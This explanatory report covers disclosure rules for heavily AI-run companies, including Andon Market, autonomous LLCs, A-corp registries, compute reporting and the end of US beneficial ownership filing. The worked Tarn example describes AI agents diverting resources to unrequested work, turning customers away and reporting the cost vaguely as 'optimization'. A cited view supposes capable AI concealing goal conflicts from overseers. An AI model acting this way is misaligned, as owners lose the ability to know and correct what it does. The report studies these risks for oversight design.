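# Mandatory disclosure rules and what they would show regulators about AI-run organizations

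## AI-run organizations, loss of human direction, and the parts of a disclosure rule

Mandatory disclosure rules are laws that require companies, public agencies and other organizations to give specified information to a regulator or the public. For example, a company may have to name its owners, a large electricity customer may have to report its expected demand, and an AI developer may have to report the size of its computations. Legislators wrote most of these rules to address problems other than AI, such as money laundering, hidden takeovers or overloaded grids. Businesses have begun to hand purchasing, hiring, spending and research to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, accounts or money to carry out multi-step tasks. An outsider may be unable to tell whether humans still direct such a business. Existing filings are the natural place to check, since regulators already receive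 them, but regulators first need to know what to look for.

An AI-run organization is a company, agency or unit in which AI systems take most operating decisions while humans keep the formal titles. Operating decisions are daily ones, such as what to buy, whom to pay, what to charge and who works when. Measuring an AI system's share of them is hard. The definition does not imply that anything has gone wrong. The term for that is drift, a growing gap between what an organization does and what the humans entitled to direct it want or know about.

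### What counts as drift

The relevant humans are those with a legal right to give orders, usually owners, directors and officers. An owner may dislike what the company is doing and find that no instruction changes it. Or the owner may be content only because the monthly summary omits something alarming. Both are forms of drift, and both can happen without AI, since employees have always done things their boards didn't want and never heard about. But AI agents greatly increase the number of decisions nobody sees, and they replace people who might have told someone about those decisions.

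Unreviewed decisions are, by themselves, little evidence that an organization has lost human direction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that AI agents already make innumerable decisions that no human conceives, reviews or ratifies, and that this is the purpose of delegating. In late 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It had a starting balance of $1,000 and could place single orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. This was ordinary delegation, because humans set the limits in advance and could lose only a small amount. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people may start to lose influence through delegation when they grow more dependent on the systems and practical options for contesting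 or replacing them disappear. The useful test is therefore whether the humans in charge could still find out what the agents do and change it, even if they rarely do so.

In fraud, unlike drift, some human knows what is going on, intends it and hides it, so an investigator can look for that person. In a company that has drifted, there may be no such person, and the officers may sign a false statement in good faith. Penalties that apply only to people who knowingly lie would then apply to no one.

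Plain error is the most common of these and the easiest to mistake for drift. An agent orders the wrong thing or forgets a rule, and someone notices and corrects it. If nobody notices and the agent keeps building on the mistake, the error can become drift. There is no sharp line between the two, since the difference depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

### Businesses that AI agents ran in 2026

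The fullest public record concerns Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that Andon Labs opened on 1 April 2026. An agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude models, runs the shop. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card, internet access and an instruction to turn a profit. It chose the merchandise, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people by video call with the camera off, and arranged rubbish collection and an alarm system. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) also lists banking, bookkeeping, pricing, surveillance cameras and shift planning among Luna's tasks. In Fortune (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers".

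Humans nevertheless signed the lease and still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. The lab also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law, etailment reports.

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Lab staff prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation, though headlines treated the event as a machine firing a person. By the definitions above, this is an AI-run shop that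 made a plain error, and humans were close enough to catch it, although it took them months.

The shop describes itself differently. An archived copy of Andon Market's home page calls the shop "AI-owned" and has a motto signed "Luna, Owner". On paper the shop is a subsidiary of a company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright. A post in Luna's voice, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, denies that there is "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain", although there was one in at least the dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. Even if it has other purposes, a company selling the idea of autonomous organizations gains by overstating how autonomous its shop is, whereas a company under investigation would have an incentive to understate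 it. Even simple numbers are hard to settle from outside. etailment reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months, whereas Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was "down $62,000". One of them has probably confused the amount left with the amount lost.

In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) describes how the trouble there came from counterparties, many of which asked for BankID, a personal Swedish digital identity that an AI system cannot hold. This cost the café money because Mona signed a three-year fixed-price contract with the utility Vattenfall instead of finding the cheapest electricity supplier.

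The only evidence for the third case is the company's own statements. Skyfall AI, a startup, said in July 2026 that it would buy a software or online retail business for about $1 million, put an AI system in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue in six months. InternetUA's *У США хочуть довірити ШІ керування реальною компанією* (2026) relays the plan from Gizmodo and Forbes. On 9 November, Skyfall AI announced in a press release that it had acquired three businesses and was running them "autonomously". According to the same press release, a human owner sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions.

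These firms all advertise what their AI systems do, so they are a poor sample of the firms a regulator would worry about. They do show that agents can manage the bank card, supplier list and staff rota of a real business, but they offer no documented instance of drift. Current agents may also be too clumsy to drift far without attracting attention, because the owner of a shop that loses $40,000 in five months has good reason to investigate.

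### Why the law may not notice

Company law in the United States requires companies to disclose little about who makes their decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software alone could end up controlling a limited liability company (LLC), a common and flexible form of business whose owners are called members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out four steps. First, a founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. Second, the founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, which says the LLC will act as an autonomous system determines. Third, the founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC. Fourth, the founder leaves. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but no human inside it has a say in what it does.

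The last step is disputed. Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member has left, and he cites statutes that define an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's own law allows for periods with no members. His better reply here is that the dispute hardly matters, because a founder could create two LLCs, have each admit the other as a member, and then leave both, so that each is the other's only remaining member. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 scattered strangers as members for a nominal fee, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no. The company would then have many human members, but they would be unable to change anything.

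An AI-run company would be hard to detect because operating agreements are private, and the uniform act that many states follow requires only a certificate with basic details such as the company's name, address and registered agent. Bayern adds that an organizer could give a false name for a member. It would be enough for one state to permit such companies, because other states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed. LoPucki (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic Entities* that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

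Bayern argues that statutes permit such companies but does not claim that they are common. Drift is a more ordinary route to nearly the same result. Bayern regards the software's control as fragile if a company's founder stays on, since the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time. Under drift, the founder keeps that power but never learns of a reason to use it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organizations already contain AI agents that nobody approved and that directors are often unaware of them, but they give no survey evidence for this.

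*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why humans might not notice that they are no longer directing AI-run organizations. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot stray too far from what people will tolerate. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. As AI systems replace human work, both the steering and the dependence weaken. Competition weakens human control further, because firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that cede control. The work also becomes too fast, large and complex for humans to follow.

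Their subject is whole societies, but the mechanism is visible in one shop. Kaia Rivera, who opens Andon Market in the mornings, told the New York Times that Luna forgets things and that she has to "boss the boss", according to Entrepreneur. Nobody gave her that task, and she does it because she is there. A company that replaces the last employee in her position saves a salary but loses a check that appeared in no organization chart. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts of whole societies assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside the slow loss of human influence. This objection is much stronger against forecasts about civilization than against the claim that a particular company could lose its human direction with the agents it already has.

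### The six parts of a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to give specified information to a regulator or the public. Every such duty has to settle the same six matters, and a gap in any of them can make the rest useless.

1. Who files. It may be the organization itself or somebody who deals with it, such as its bank, cloud provider or electricity utility.
2. What triggers the duty. The trigger, or threshold, is a size or an event: the founding of a company, a number of megawatts, a change of owner. A duty that arises once, at founding, will miss whatever changes afterwards.
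3. What the filer must report. A name and address are easy to supply and cost little to check. How a company makes decisions is harder to put on a form.
4. Who receives it. A filing may go to one regulator in confidence, to several, or onto a public register where competitors and journalists can read it.
5. Who checks it. Verification means a check by someone other than the filer that a filing is true and complete. Completeness is usually the harder half, since an inspector can test a statement on the page more easily than find one that is missing.
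6. What happens to those who do not comply. The law may provide for a fine, the loss of a licence or the closing of an account, and the authorities may or may not ever impose it.

A proposal in Wyoming came close to the right question for the third part but still fell short. LexDAO (2022) suggested to a committee of the state legislature that a decentralized autonomous organization, a company whose rules run partly as software, should state in its founding articles how far algorithms would manage it. The company would tick one box, with choices ranging from "Highly algorithmic, emergency intervention only" to a traditional agreement in which software supports functions like voting. Few filings require anything so direct. But the founders would tick the box before the company had done anything, and if algorithms later took on more or less of the management, the old answer would stay on file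 unless the law required a new filing.

The box is also a self-report, meaning information an organization files about itself. A third-party record is information about the organization filed by its supplier, bank, cloud provider or utility. Andon Market produced both, though no law required it to. Its website was a self-report, and it wrongly named Luna as the owner. The landlord had a lease with human signatures on it. Anthropic had charges of about $20,000 for the use of its models, roughly equal to the shop's revenue by etailment's figures, which is decent evidence that an AI system was doing a great deal of work there. If an organization has drifted, its self-report may be wrong without anyone having lied. Third-party records are harder to distort because suppliers have to keep their own accounts accurate and usually want to be paid. But each supplier sees only part of what the organization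 does. A bank knows that a payment left the account, for example, but may not know whether a person or an agent decided on it.

### A company to test the rules on

It helps to have one imaginary company against which to hold each rule. Call it Tarn. It sells data processing to other businesses, and its numbers are these:

| Feature | Tarn |
|---|---|
| Owner of record | One human |
| Officers | Two humans, a chief executive and a finance chief |
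| Payments and contracts that AI agents approve | 10,000 a month |
| Rented computing | One cloud account |
| Own site | 80 megawatts |

A staff this small is plausible. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ben Broca runs Polsia, whose AI tools operate small firms, from his living room, and that Polsia has 10,000 paying customers and revenue heading for about $10 million a year.

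The two officers cannot read everything. If each spends 160 hours a month on nothing but review, they have 19,200 minutes for 10,000 approvals, or a little under two minutes apiece. Suppose they check a random 100 each month instead, and the owner would object to 10 of the 10,000. The chance that the sample includes at least one of those 10 is about 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or just under 10 percent. Over a year, it rises to roughly 70 percent. Such checks could help, but the calculation assumes that the officers pick the sample themselves and would recognize a bad approval. It no longer applies if the agents choose which items to send up for review.

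Tarn might drift from its owner's direction as follows. The owner instructs the agents to serve customers, keep a cash reserve and start no new line of business without asking. In the third month, the agents use idle machines at the site to test better ways of scheduling the work, which is sensible and saves money. By the ninth month, the tests use 20 of the site's 80 megawatts, and the agents have bought more cloud capacity to keep customers served. The cost appears under "optimization" in the monthly report, which the agents write and the officers sign. The owner reads only the first page, which shows that profits are up. By the eighteenth month, the tests use 40 megawatts, and the agents are turning customers away to make room for them. Every payment has stayed within its limit, and every invoice has been genuine. The owner could still honestly describe Tarn's business as "data processing",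 and the owner of record, the officers and the registered address have not changed.

Small changes to the story would make this a different case. If the owner had read about the tests in the ninth month and told the agents to carry on, while still able to stop them, it would be delegation, though perhaps unwise. If the finance chief had known that half the site was working on something else and had chosen the word "optimization" to hide it, it would be fraud. If the agents had enlarged the cloud account twice by mistake and an officer had cancelled one of the orders the following week, it would be the kind of error every company makes.

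## Four views on what organizations should have to report

Tarn's public filings stayed the same while half its site switched to work that the owner had not asked for. People who write about disclosure disagree over what would have exposed this. Some would start by requiring the company to name a human who must answer for it. Others would rely on records from the firms that sell it computing and electricity. Still others would make the company report directly what its AI systems do. Some officials and legal scholars think most mandatory filings reveal too little to justify the burden, and would want good evidence before adding another.

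The people who hold these views were thinking about money launderers, dangerous AI models or the paperwork of small firms, and hardly any of them had a company like Tarn in mind. The views also overlap. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing, co-wrote the two main works on supplier records and put his name to a proposal for direct reporting by AI developers.

### A human who answers for every company and agent

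Transparency International and Global Witness, two campaigning organizations, have argued for years that companies should have to name their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. A company can hold a bank account and sign a lease but can't be imprisoned, and an investigator who finds only another company behind it has to start again. Owners' names also help investigators link companies that look separate. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings*, an article from the advertising trade press, gives the example of a banned advertiser who comes back under a new company name. The advertising platform can check the new company's certificate of incorporation, which gives an agent and an address but not the name of the person who owns the shares.

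Arbel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and the connection improves. Three months later the FBI calls, because somewhere in the chain an agent used default passwords to get onto a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to having run the one that approved the connection. It is hard even to say how many AI actors took part, because the assistant and its seventeen copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen.

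Their proposal avoids the count by tying each act to a company and each company to a human. They call it the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp: a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. A human forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A later change of owner takes effect only when the parties record it publicly, as with land.
2. A national registry lists the A-corp under a number and stores its public key, a string of data that lets anyone check the A-corp's digital signature.
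3. The owner hands the matching private key, which produces the signature, to an AI manager. Whatever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager issues tokens, which are limited permissions, to other agents. One agent may look at network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. The manager can withdraw a token at any time.
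5. Anyone dealing with an agent checks its signature against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second. The registry could also list each agent's limits, so that an order above the limit fails in the way a card payment does.
6. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the signature back through the tokens to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

None of this needs new technology, since web browsers already check the identity of sites in much the same way, billions of times a day. Getting people to use credentials is harder. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, buyers of illegal goods prefer sellers without any, and many honest businesses would rather not check. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents that take economically significant actions to present credentials, and businesses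 to check them or share liability for the harm. A tiered version would begin with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and with activities such as driving that can hurt strangers, much as banks already face stricter identity rules than coffee shops.

The A-corp proposal is not quite consistent about publicity. Under it, changes of ownership would be on the public record, but a business dealing with an A-corp would not need to learn who owns it, just as a shop does not learn the identity of the person whose card number it charges. These positions are compatible only if looking up the owner is a separate step that most businesses skip.

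Blycha and colleagues also propose a registry, in which each AI system belongs to one or more identified legal persons. They point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. A legal person may be a company, however, so their registry could identify only Tarn itself. The A-corp rules would at least identify Tarn's owner as well.

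Even so, Tarn would pass every check. Its owner is on file, its agents hold valid tokens and its purchases stay within their limits. In the eighteenth month the registry would still correctly identify its owner, who would not know what the company was doing. Arbel and colleagues intend the A-corp to run without continuous human oversight. They expect its goals to settle close to those of the AI managers that hold its keys, because a manager has good reason to share broad permissions only with agents that share its goals. Nothing in that mechanism brings the company's goals closer to its owner's. In a footnote they consider an owner whose AI systems have aims of their own. They give her two possible responses, both of which require her to have noticed those aims: she might take the assets out as dividends and wind the company up, or, if profits are good, let the systems spend some of the money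 on their aims as a sort of salary.

Defenders of the A-corp can answer that an owner who may lose her stake has a reason to look. If she underfunded the company or used it as cover for fraud, a court could reach her personal assets too, so she ought to read past the first page of the monthly report. The signatures would also help investigators, because each cloud purchase would carry a record of the permission behind it and the agents could not later relabel the purchase as "optimization". But the tests on Tarn's own idle machines involved no outside party, so no one would have received a signature for them.

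### Records of computing, cloud use and power

Running AI systems takes chips, data centre space and electricity, and each usually comes from a supplier that keeps its own records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States government use this by regulating the companies that sell compute, or processing capacity, which are mostly large cloud companies. They would have to identify customers who buy very large amounts of AI computing, much as banks identify account holders, and report those above a set threshold.

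*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for cloud providers, who would keep records, secure their infrastructure, verify what customers claim about their work and act against customers who break the rules. A provider would not always have to read a customer's data to verify a claim, because the number of chips, how they are connected and how many hours they run give some indication of whether the customer is training a large model.

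The case is strongest for its original purpose, finding companies that train the most capable models. Such a training run needs more chips than most providers can supply, and its cost is hard to hide. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government by a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, relies on the same fact. The leading systems are few and use very large amounts of specialized hardware, so a high reporting threshold would cover them and exempt nearly everyone else. METR adds that this holds "within the current paradigm of AI progress".

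Supplier records would also have given an early sign of drift at Tarn. By the ninth month its cloud invoice had gone up, and the site's electricity use probably had too, as idle machines started running. Both facts were available outside the company when the owner knew neither.

Power readings don't show what the computing is for. When Tarn's agents later moved machines from customers' work to the tests, the site may have kept drawing about the same power, so even perfect meter readings might not have revealed the most serious part of Tarn's drift to a regulator. A rise in power use would also be ambiguous, since a data-processing company that buys more computing usually has more customers.

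Size thresholds also fit AI-run organizations badly. Tarn is unusual in having an 80-megawatt site. Andon Market, a shop, trains no AI models and rents no supercomputer, so any computing threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a vast number of ordinary businesses. Regulators would probably learn more about firms like this from the company that sells them access to an AI model, as Anthropic's charges to the shop suggest. The proposals aimed at chips and data centres do not extend that far down the supply chain.

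Customers can also respond by dividing their work between providers, renting abroad or buying their own chips. How much this matters depends on the size of what they are trying to hide. An office full of purchasing agents is much easier to hide this way than a frontier training run.

### Reports on what AI does, decides and gets wrong

Regulators who want to know what an organization's AI systems do could ask the organization, which seems more sensible than inferring it from the electricity bill. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers of the most capable models could report and to whom. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were on staff, so part of the industry was willing to put its name to such a scheme.

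One proposal sorts the information into three groups. The first covers development and deployment, including current and planned training runs, the computing and data involved, and the fields in which customers use the model. Developers would give this to government only, because it is commercially sensitive. The second covers risks and harms, including the results of safety tests, incidents, and signs of dangerous abilities such as deception or help with weapons. The third covers safeguards, both technical measures and the company's internal procedures. Information about harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive it only if it also contributed, which gives companies a reason to join. The proposal acknowledges that the groups overlap, since a method for controlling a model can be both a capability and a safeguard, and it offers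 worked examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity instead of a definition.

Two items on their list come close to addressing human direction. The first is the near miss, a harm that almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, omits near misses because it records only tangible harm from systems already in use. Aviation, which they hold up as a model, has long-established reporting practices, and a report of a near miss can teach as much as a report of a crash. The second item is an account of internal controls, including the occasions when they failed or the company did not apply them. If Tarn had to file such an account, it would have to disclose that for eighteen months nobody had checked what "optimization" meant.

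METR addresses delegation more directly. It shares the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competitive pressure will push humans out of critical decisions, and adds that this could happen even if every agent had harmless goals. It recommended that the government measure how much leading AI developers and other critical industries rely on AI. For research, it suggested using the ratio of a developer's spending on computing to its spending on staff. It also wanted the Census Bureau, which already surveys tens of thousands of firms about their AI use every two weeks, to ask more questions. Such a survey is meant to track the economy rather than individual companies, so it would support a filing duty but not replace it.

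The spending ratio works poorly for Tarn. Tarn employs no researchers, so the denominator is zero. If the officers' salaries are used instead, the ratio was already extreme in the months when the agents were doing exactly what the owner wanted. The amount of computing used for tests would be much more useful, because it rose as the company drifted. METR offers the ratio only as an example, and a sharp change in it would be informative for a developer with hundreds of scientists.

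All direct reporting depends on the filer knowing the answer and being willing to give it. At Tarn, the agents keep the accounts and draft the reports. METR itself considers it plausible that a very capable system will notice a conflict between its goals and its overseer's, and conceal it. If that is right, reports that such systems help write are least reliable in the cases that matter most. METR proposes that neutral third parties verify AI companies' claims, at least if the stakes rise. Kolt and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to test developers' claims, but they say governments do not yet have the combination of tight security, technical skill, legal authority and independence that the agency receiving the information would need.

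There is still a good argument for requiring disclosure. A finance chief who must sign a figure for how many payments a human reviewed has to find out what the figure is, and may be unhappy with it. The duty can therefore do some good inside the company before any regulator reads the filing. This works only if the rules require specific information and there are consequences for signing a careless answer.

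### The case that filings cost more than they reveal

In August 2026 the US Treasury permanently stopped requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 anti-money-laundering law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the department's press release, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), that the new rule lifted a burden from "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, will also delete the information Americans had already filed.

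The reasoning and most of the numbers come from the interim version of the rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). The statute lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if reports from it would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against money laundering and other crimes. The Secretary found that both conditions held for all domestic companies, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed. Most of these companies are small, and the great majority are honest. FinCEN put the cost of making them file, in labour alone, as follows:

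| Type of report | First year | Each later year | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reports | $21.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Updated reports | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.0 billion |

The burden on a single company is modest. FinCEN's estimates, as reported by PPC Land, range from 90 minutes and about $82 for a simple initial report to nearly 11 hours and $2,593 for a complicated one. The totals are large because so many companies had to file. In *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, a memorandum from the law firm Mayer Brown, Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues put the number at about 32 million before FinCEN dropped the requirement for US companies and about 20,000, all of them foreign, afterward. A new AI filing required of every company could also create a large total burden, even if each report took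 little work.

FinCEN expects to save companies about $9 billion and 91.5 million hours a year, according to PPC Land. The dollar figure may overstate the yearly savings. It is close to the sum of FinCEN's two five-year cost averages, which spread a very expensive first year over the four that follow, and FinCEN estimated that companies had already incurred about 40 percent of the first-year cost. Its estimates for later years alone total $5.6 billion. Almost all the savings come from the interim rule, which had already released the companies from reporting. The August 2026 rule adds about $233,000 in its first year and $209,000 a year afterwards, according to *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

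Costs did not settle the matter. FinCEN had most of these figures in 2022, when it decided that the reports were worth having. Officials later placed a different value on the information, a reassessment that FinCEN attributes to the change of administration in January 2025. The honesty of most owners also supports the Treasury's case less than it seems to. A register exists to help find the few who are hiding something, and the number of honest filers affects the cost of each discovery but not its usefulness. The Treasury's stronger argument is that banks must still ask who owns a corporate customer when it opens an account, so some of the information exists elsewhere. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026, arguing that the Treasury had rewritten the law by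 exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover.

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the broader attack. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they examined disclosure duties in lending, medicine, privacy and many other areas, and concluded that the method fails chronically. It works only if three groups each do something difficult. Lawmakers must identify the right information, the people who hold it must understand the duty and comply, and those who receive it must read it, understand it and use it well. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks helpful, offends few people and costs the government little. When a disclosure doesn't work, they usually require a longer one, which fewer people read.

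Most of their evidence concerns ordinary people who face unfamiliar choices, such as a patient with a consent form or a borrower with a mortgage. A regulator can hire specialists, use software to compare thousands of filings, and question the company. Their critique therefore applies fully to a website notice that a business uses AI, but less to a confidential filing that a trained examiner reads. Even so, an agency with thirty examiners and millions of reports would be roughly as unable to make use of them as the patient is with the consent form.

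An extra objection to AI filings is that nobody has agreed how to measure what companies would have to report. A company has no settled way to count its agents, as the story of the seventeen copies shows. The share of decisions that AI systems take is also an unreliable measure. Suppose Tarn's officers approve 100 items a month themselves and its agents approve 10,000, which makes the AI share 99 percent. If the agents bundle their purchases into 500 larger orders, the share falls to 83 percent, even though humans decide no more than before. METR concedes that good measures are lacking and cites a conference of economists and forecasters who found the same.

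METR treats the gap as a reason to begin measuring. Accounting offers some support for this. Profit also depends on conventions, and investors tolerate them because they stay the same from year to year. A consistent figure would be very useful for detecting drift even if its level meant little, because drift would appear as a change in the figure. But a company that may choose its own convention can also change it, and a legislator who writes the form too early may put a poor one into law.

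### Where the disagreement is about facts

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much inconvenience an honest shopkeeper should bear to help catch a money launderer, and research won't resolve that part. Much of the rest could be settled by looking at how existing rules have worked.

One such matter is whether a filing shows who actually controls a company. Supporters of ownership registers assume that the named human either runs the company or can find out who does. That is often reasonable for a money launderer, who put his money there deliberately, but Tarn's owner has full legal power over the company and no occasion to use it. A name is a good guide to who directs a heavily automated company if the named owners of such companies usually turn out to know what their agents are doing; otherwise it only shows whom to sue.

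Some filings are also easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can compare a signature with the registry, and a utility can read a meter again. No comparable record shows how many payments a human really considered, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the person thought about the payment first. Supporters of direct reporting need to show that an inspector could tell the difference from logs, interviews or test cases, and that the agents had not prepared the logs for the inspection.

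How easily filers can avoid reporting depends partly on how the rule is drafted. Bisanz and colleagues explain that the American ownership rule now exempts every domestic company, whoever owns it. A foreign investor who would have to report after registering a foreign company in the United States can therefore form one in Delaware and report nothing. Filers could try to avoid computing thresholds in similar ways, such as by splitting an account in two. It would help to know how many filers use such loopholes, because if only honest companies comply, regulators will receive filings that are reassuring but useless.

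Somebody also has to read the filings and be able to act on them. Only authorized users could ever search the American ownership database. Kolt and colleagues would divide developers' reports among government, rival companies and independent experts. The A-corp registry would depend least on readers, because software would check a credential at every transaction. Software can compare a signature with a key, or a purchase with its limit, but it would need information about what the owner thought an 80-megawatt site was for to detect that "optimization" was a strange name for half of it.

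## Does an ownership filing show who directs a company?

For fourteen months, with interruptions, the United States required most of its small companies to name the people behind them. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over a presidential veto in January 2021 to stop money launderers, tax evaders and terrorist financiers from hiding behind shell companies, which have no real business. The duty to report began on 1 January 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

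*FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (Weber and Issar, 2026) sets out the original terms. A "reporting company" was any corporation, LLC or similar entity created by filing a document with a state office, or a foreign one registered to do business in a state. It had to report on itself, the person who filed its papers and its beneficial owners. An individual was a beneficial owner if they owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company, or if they exercised "substantial control" over it, with or without shares. The control test is the closest the Act comes to requiring a company to report who directs it.

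The Act exempted 23 kinds of company, including regulated firms and large operating companies. To count as large, a company needed more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an office there, and more than $5 million in yearly sales. Tarn, with its two officers, would have had to file, while a rival with the same sales and 50 staff would not. Legislators did not have AI in mind, but their headcount test would have kept companies with few employees in the register regardless of their sales.

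Civil and criminal penalties applied to anyone who willfully failed to report or willfully gave false information. They would not have applied to an owner who truthfully reported owning Tarn, even if that owner had no idea what it was doing.

### From 33 million companies to about 28,000

Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. A federal district court blocked the Act on 3 December 2024, an appeals panel revived it on 23 December, and another panel of the same court blocked it again on 26 December, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. The Supreme Court lifted one nationwide order on 23 January, but a second order kept the filing requirement suspended until 18 February, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against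 American citizens or domestic companies, and an interim rule exempted them in March. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by then, but that number can't be used to measure their willingness to comply because the requirement had been suspended and restored so often.

The courts left the Act itself in place. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress could regulate company ownership as economic activity because the Act in effect prohibits anonymous business dealings. It also held that a uniform and limited reporting duty is not, on its face, an unreasonable search, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*. Pinner (2026) reports in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* that the Supreme Court declined on 5 October 2026 to hear two challenges. By then the Treasury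 had made its exemptions permanent, for the cost reasons already described, in a final rule that took effect on 14 August.

Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still file, and they no longer name their American owners. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* gives FinCEN's newer estimate of about 28,000 such companies, revised from 20,000. Roughly 13,000 of them, less than half, had filed by the end of 2025. Companies already registered in March 2025 had until 25 April of that year to file, and only about 1,800 new ones register annually, so most of the 15,000 missing reports were probably late.

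FinCEN also plans to delete, all at once, its data on domestic companies and on anyone it reasonably believes to be American based on documents such as passports and driver's licences. The 20 states that sued in October want a court to stop the deletion. They say the exemptions removed more than 99.9 percent of filers, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, also sued in November. They argue that investigators can't know in advance which companies they will need to look up, and that without the register they must subpoena one bank after another. Drift strengthens this argument, since a drifting company may show no outward sign until something has gone wrong. But FinCEN had already limited federal agencies' access to the register, according to a GAO report described in Accounting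 Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*.

Weber and Issar report that when commenters warned about foreigners forming American companies to avoid reporting, FinCEN pointed to banks' checks on corporate customers and left the rule unchanged. But those checks have become less frequent. According to Morrison Foerster, a February 2026 order lets a bank limit them to when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for another check. Tarn's ownership papers would have been correct when it opened its account and afterwards, so nothing in them would have prompted the bank to check again.

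### How often nobody asks for a name

Ownership rules depend on somebody checking who the customer is. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these checks by posing as customers and writing to corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects governments to be able to trace every company to its real owner. When the experiment began in 2010, governments relied almost entirely on these providers to do this, because hardly any official registry recorded real owners.

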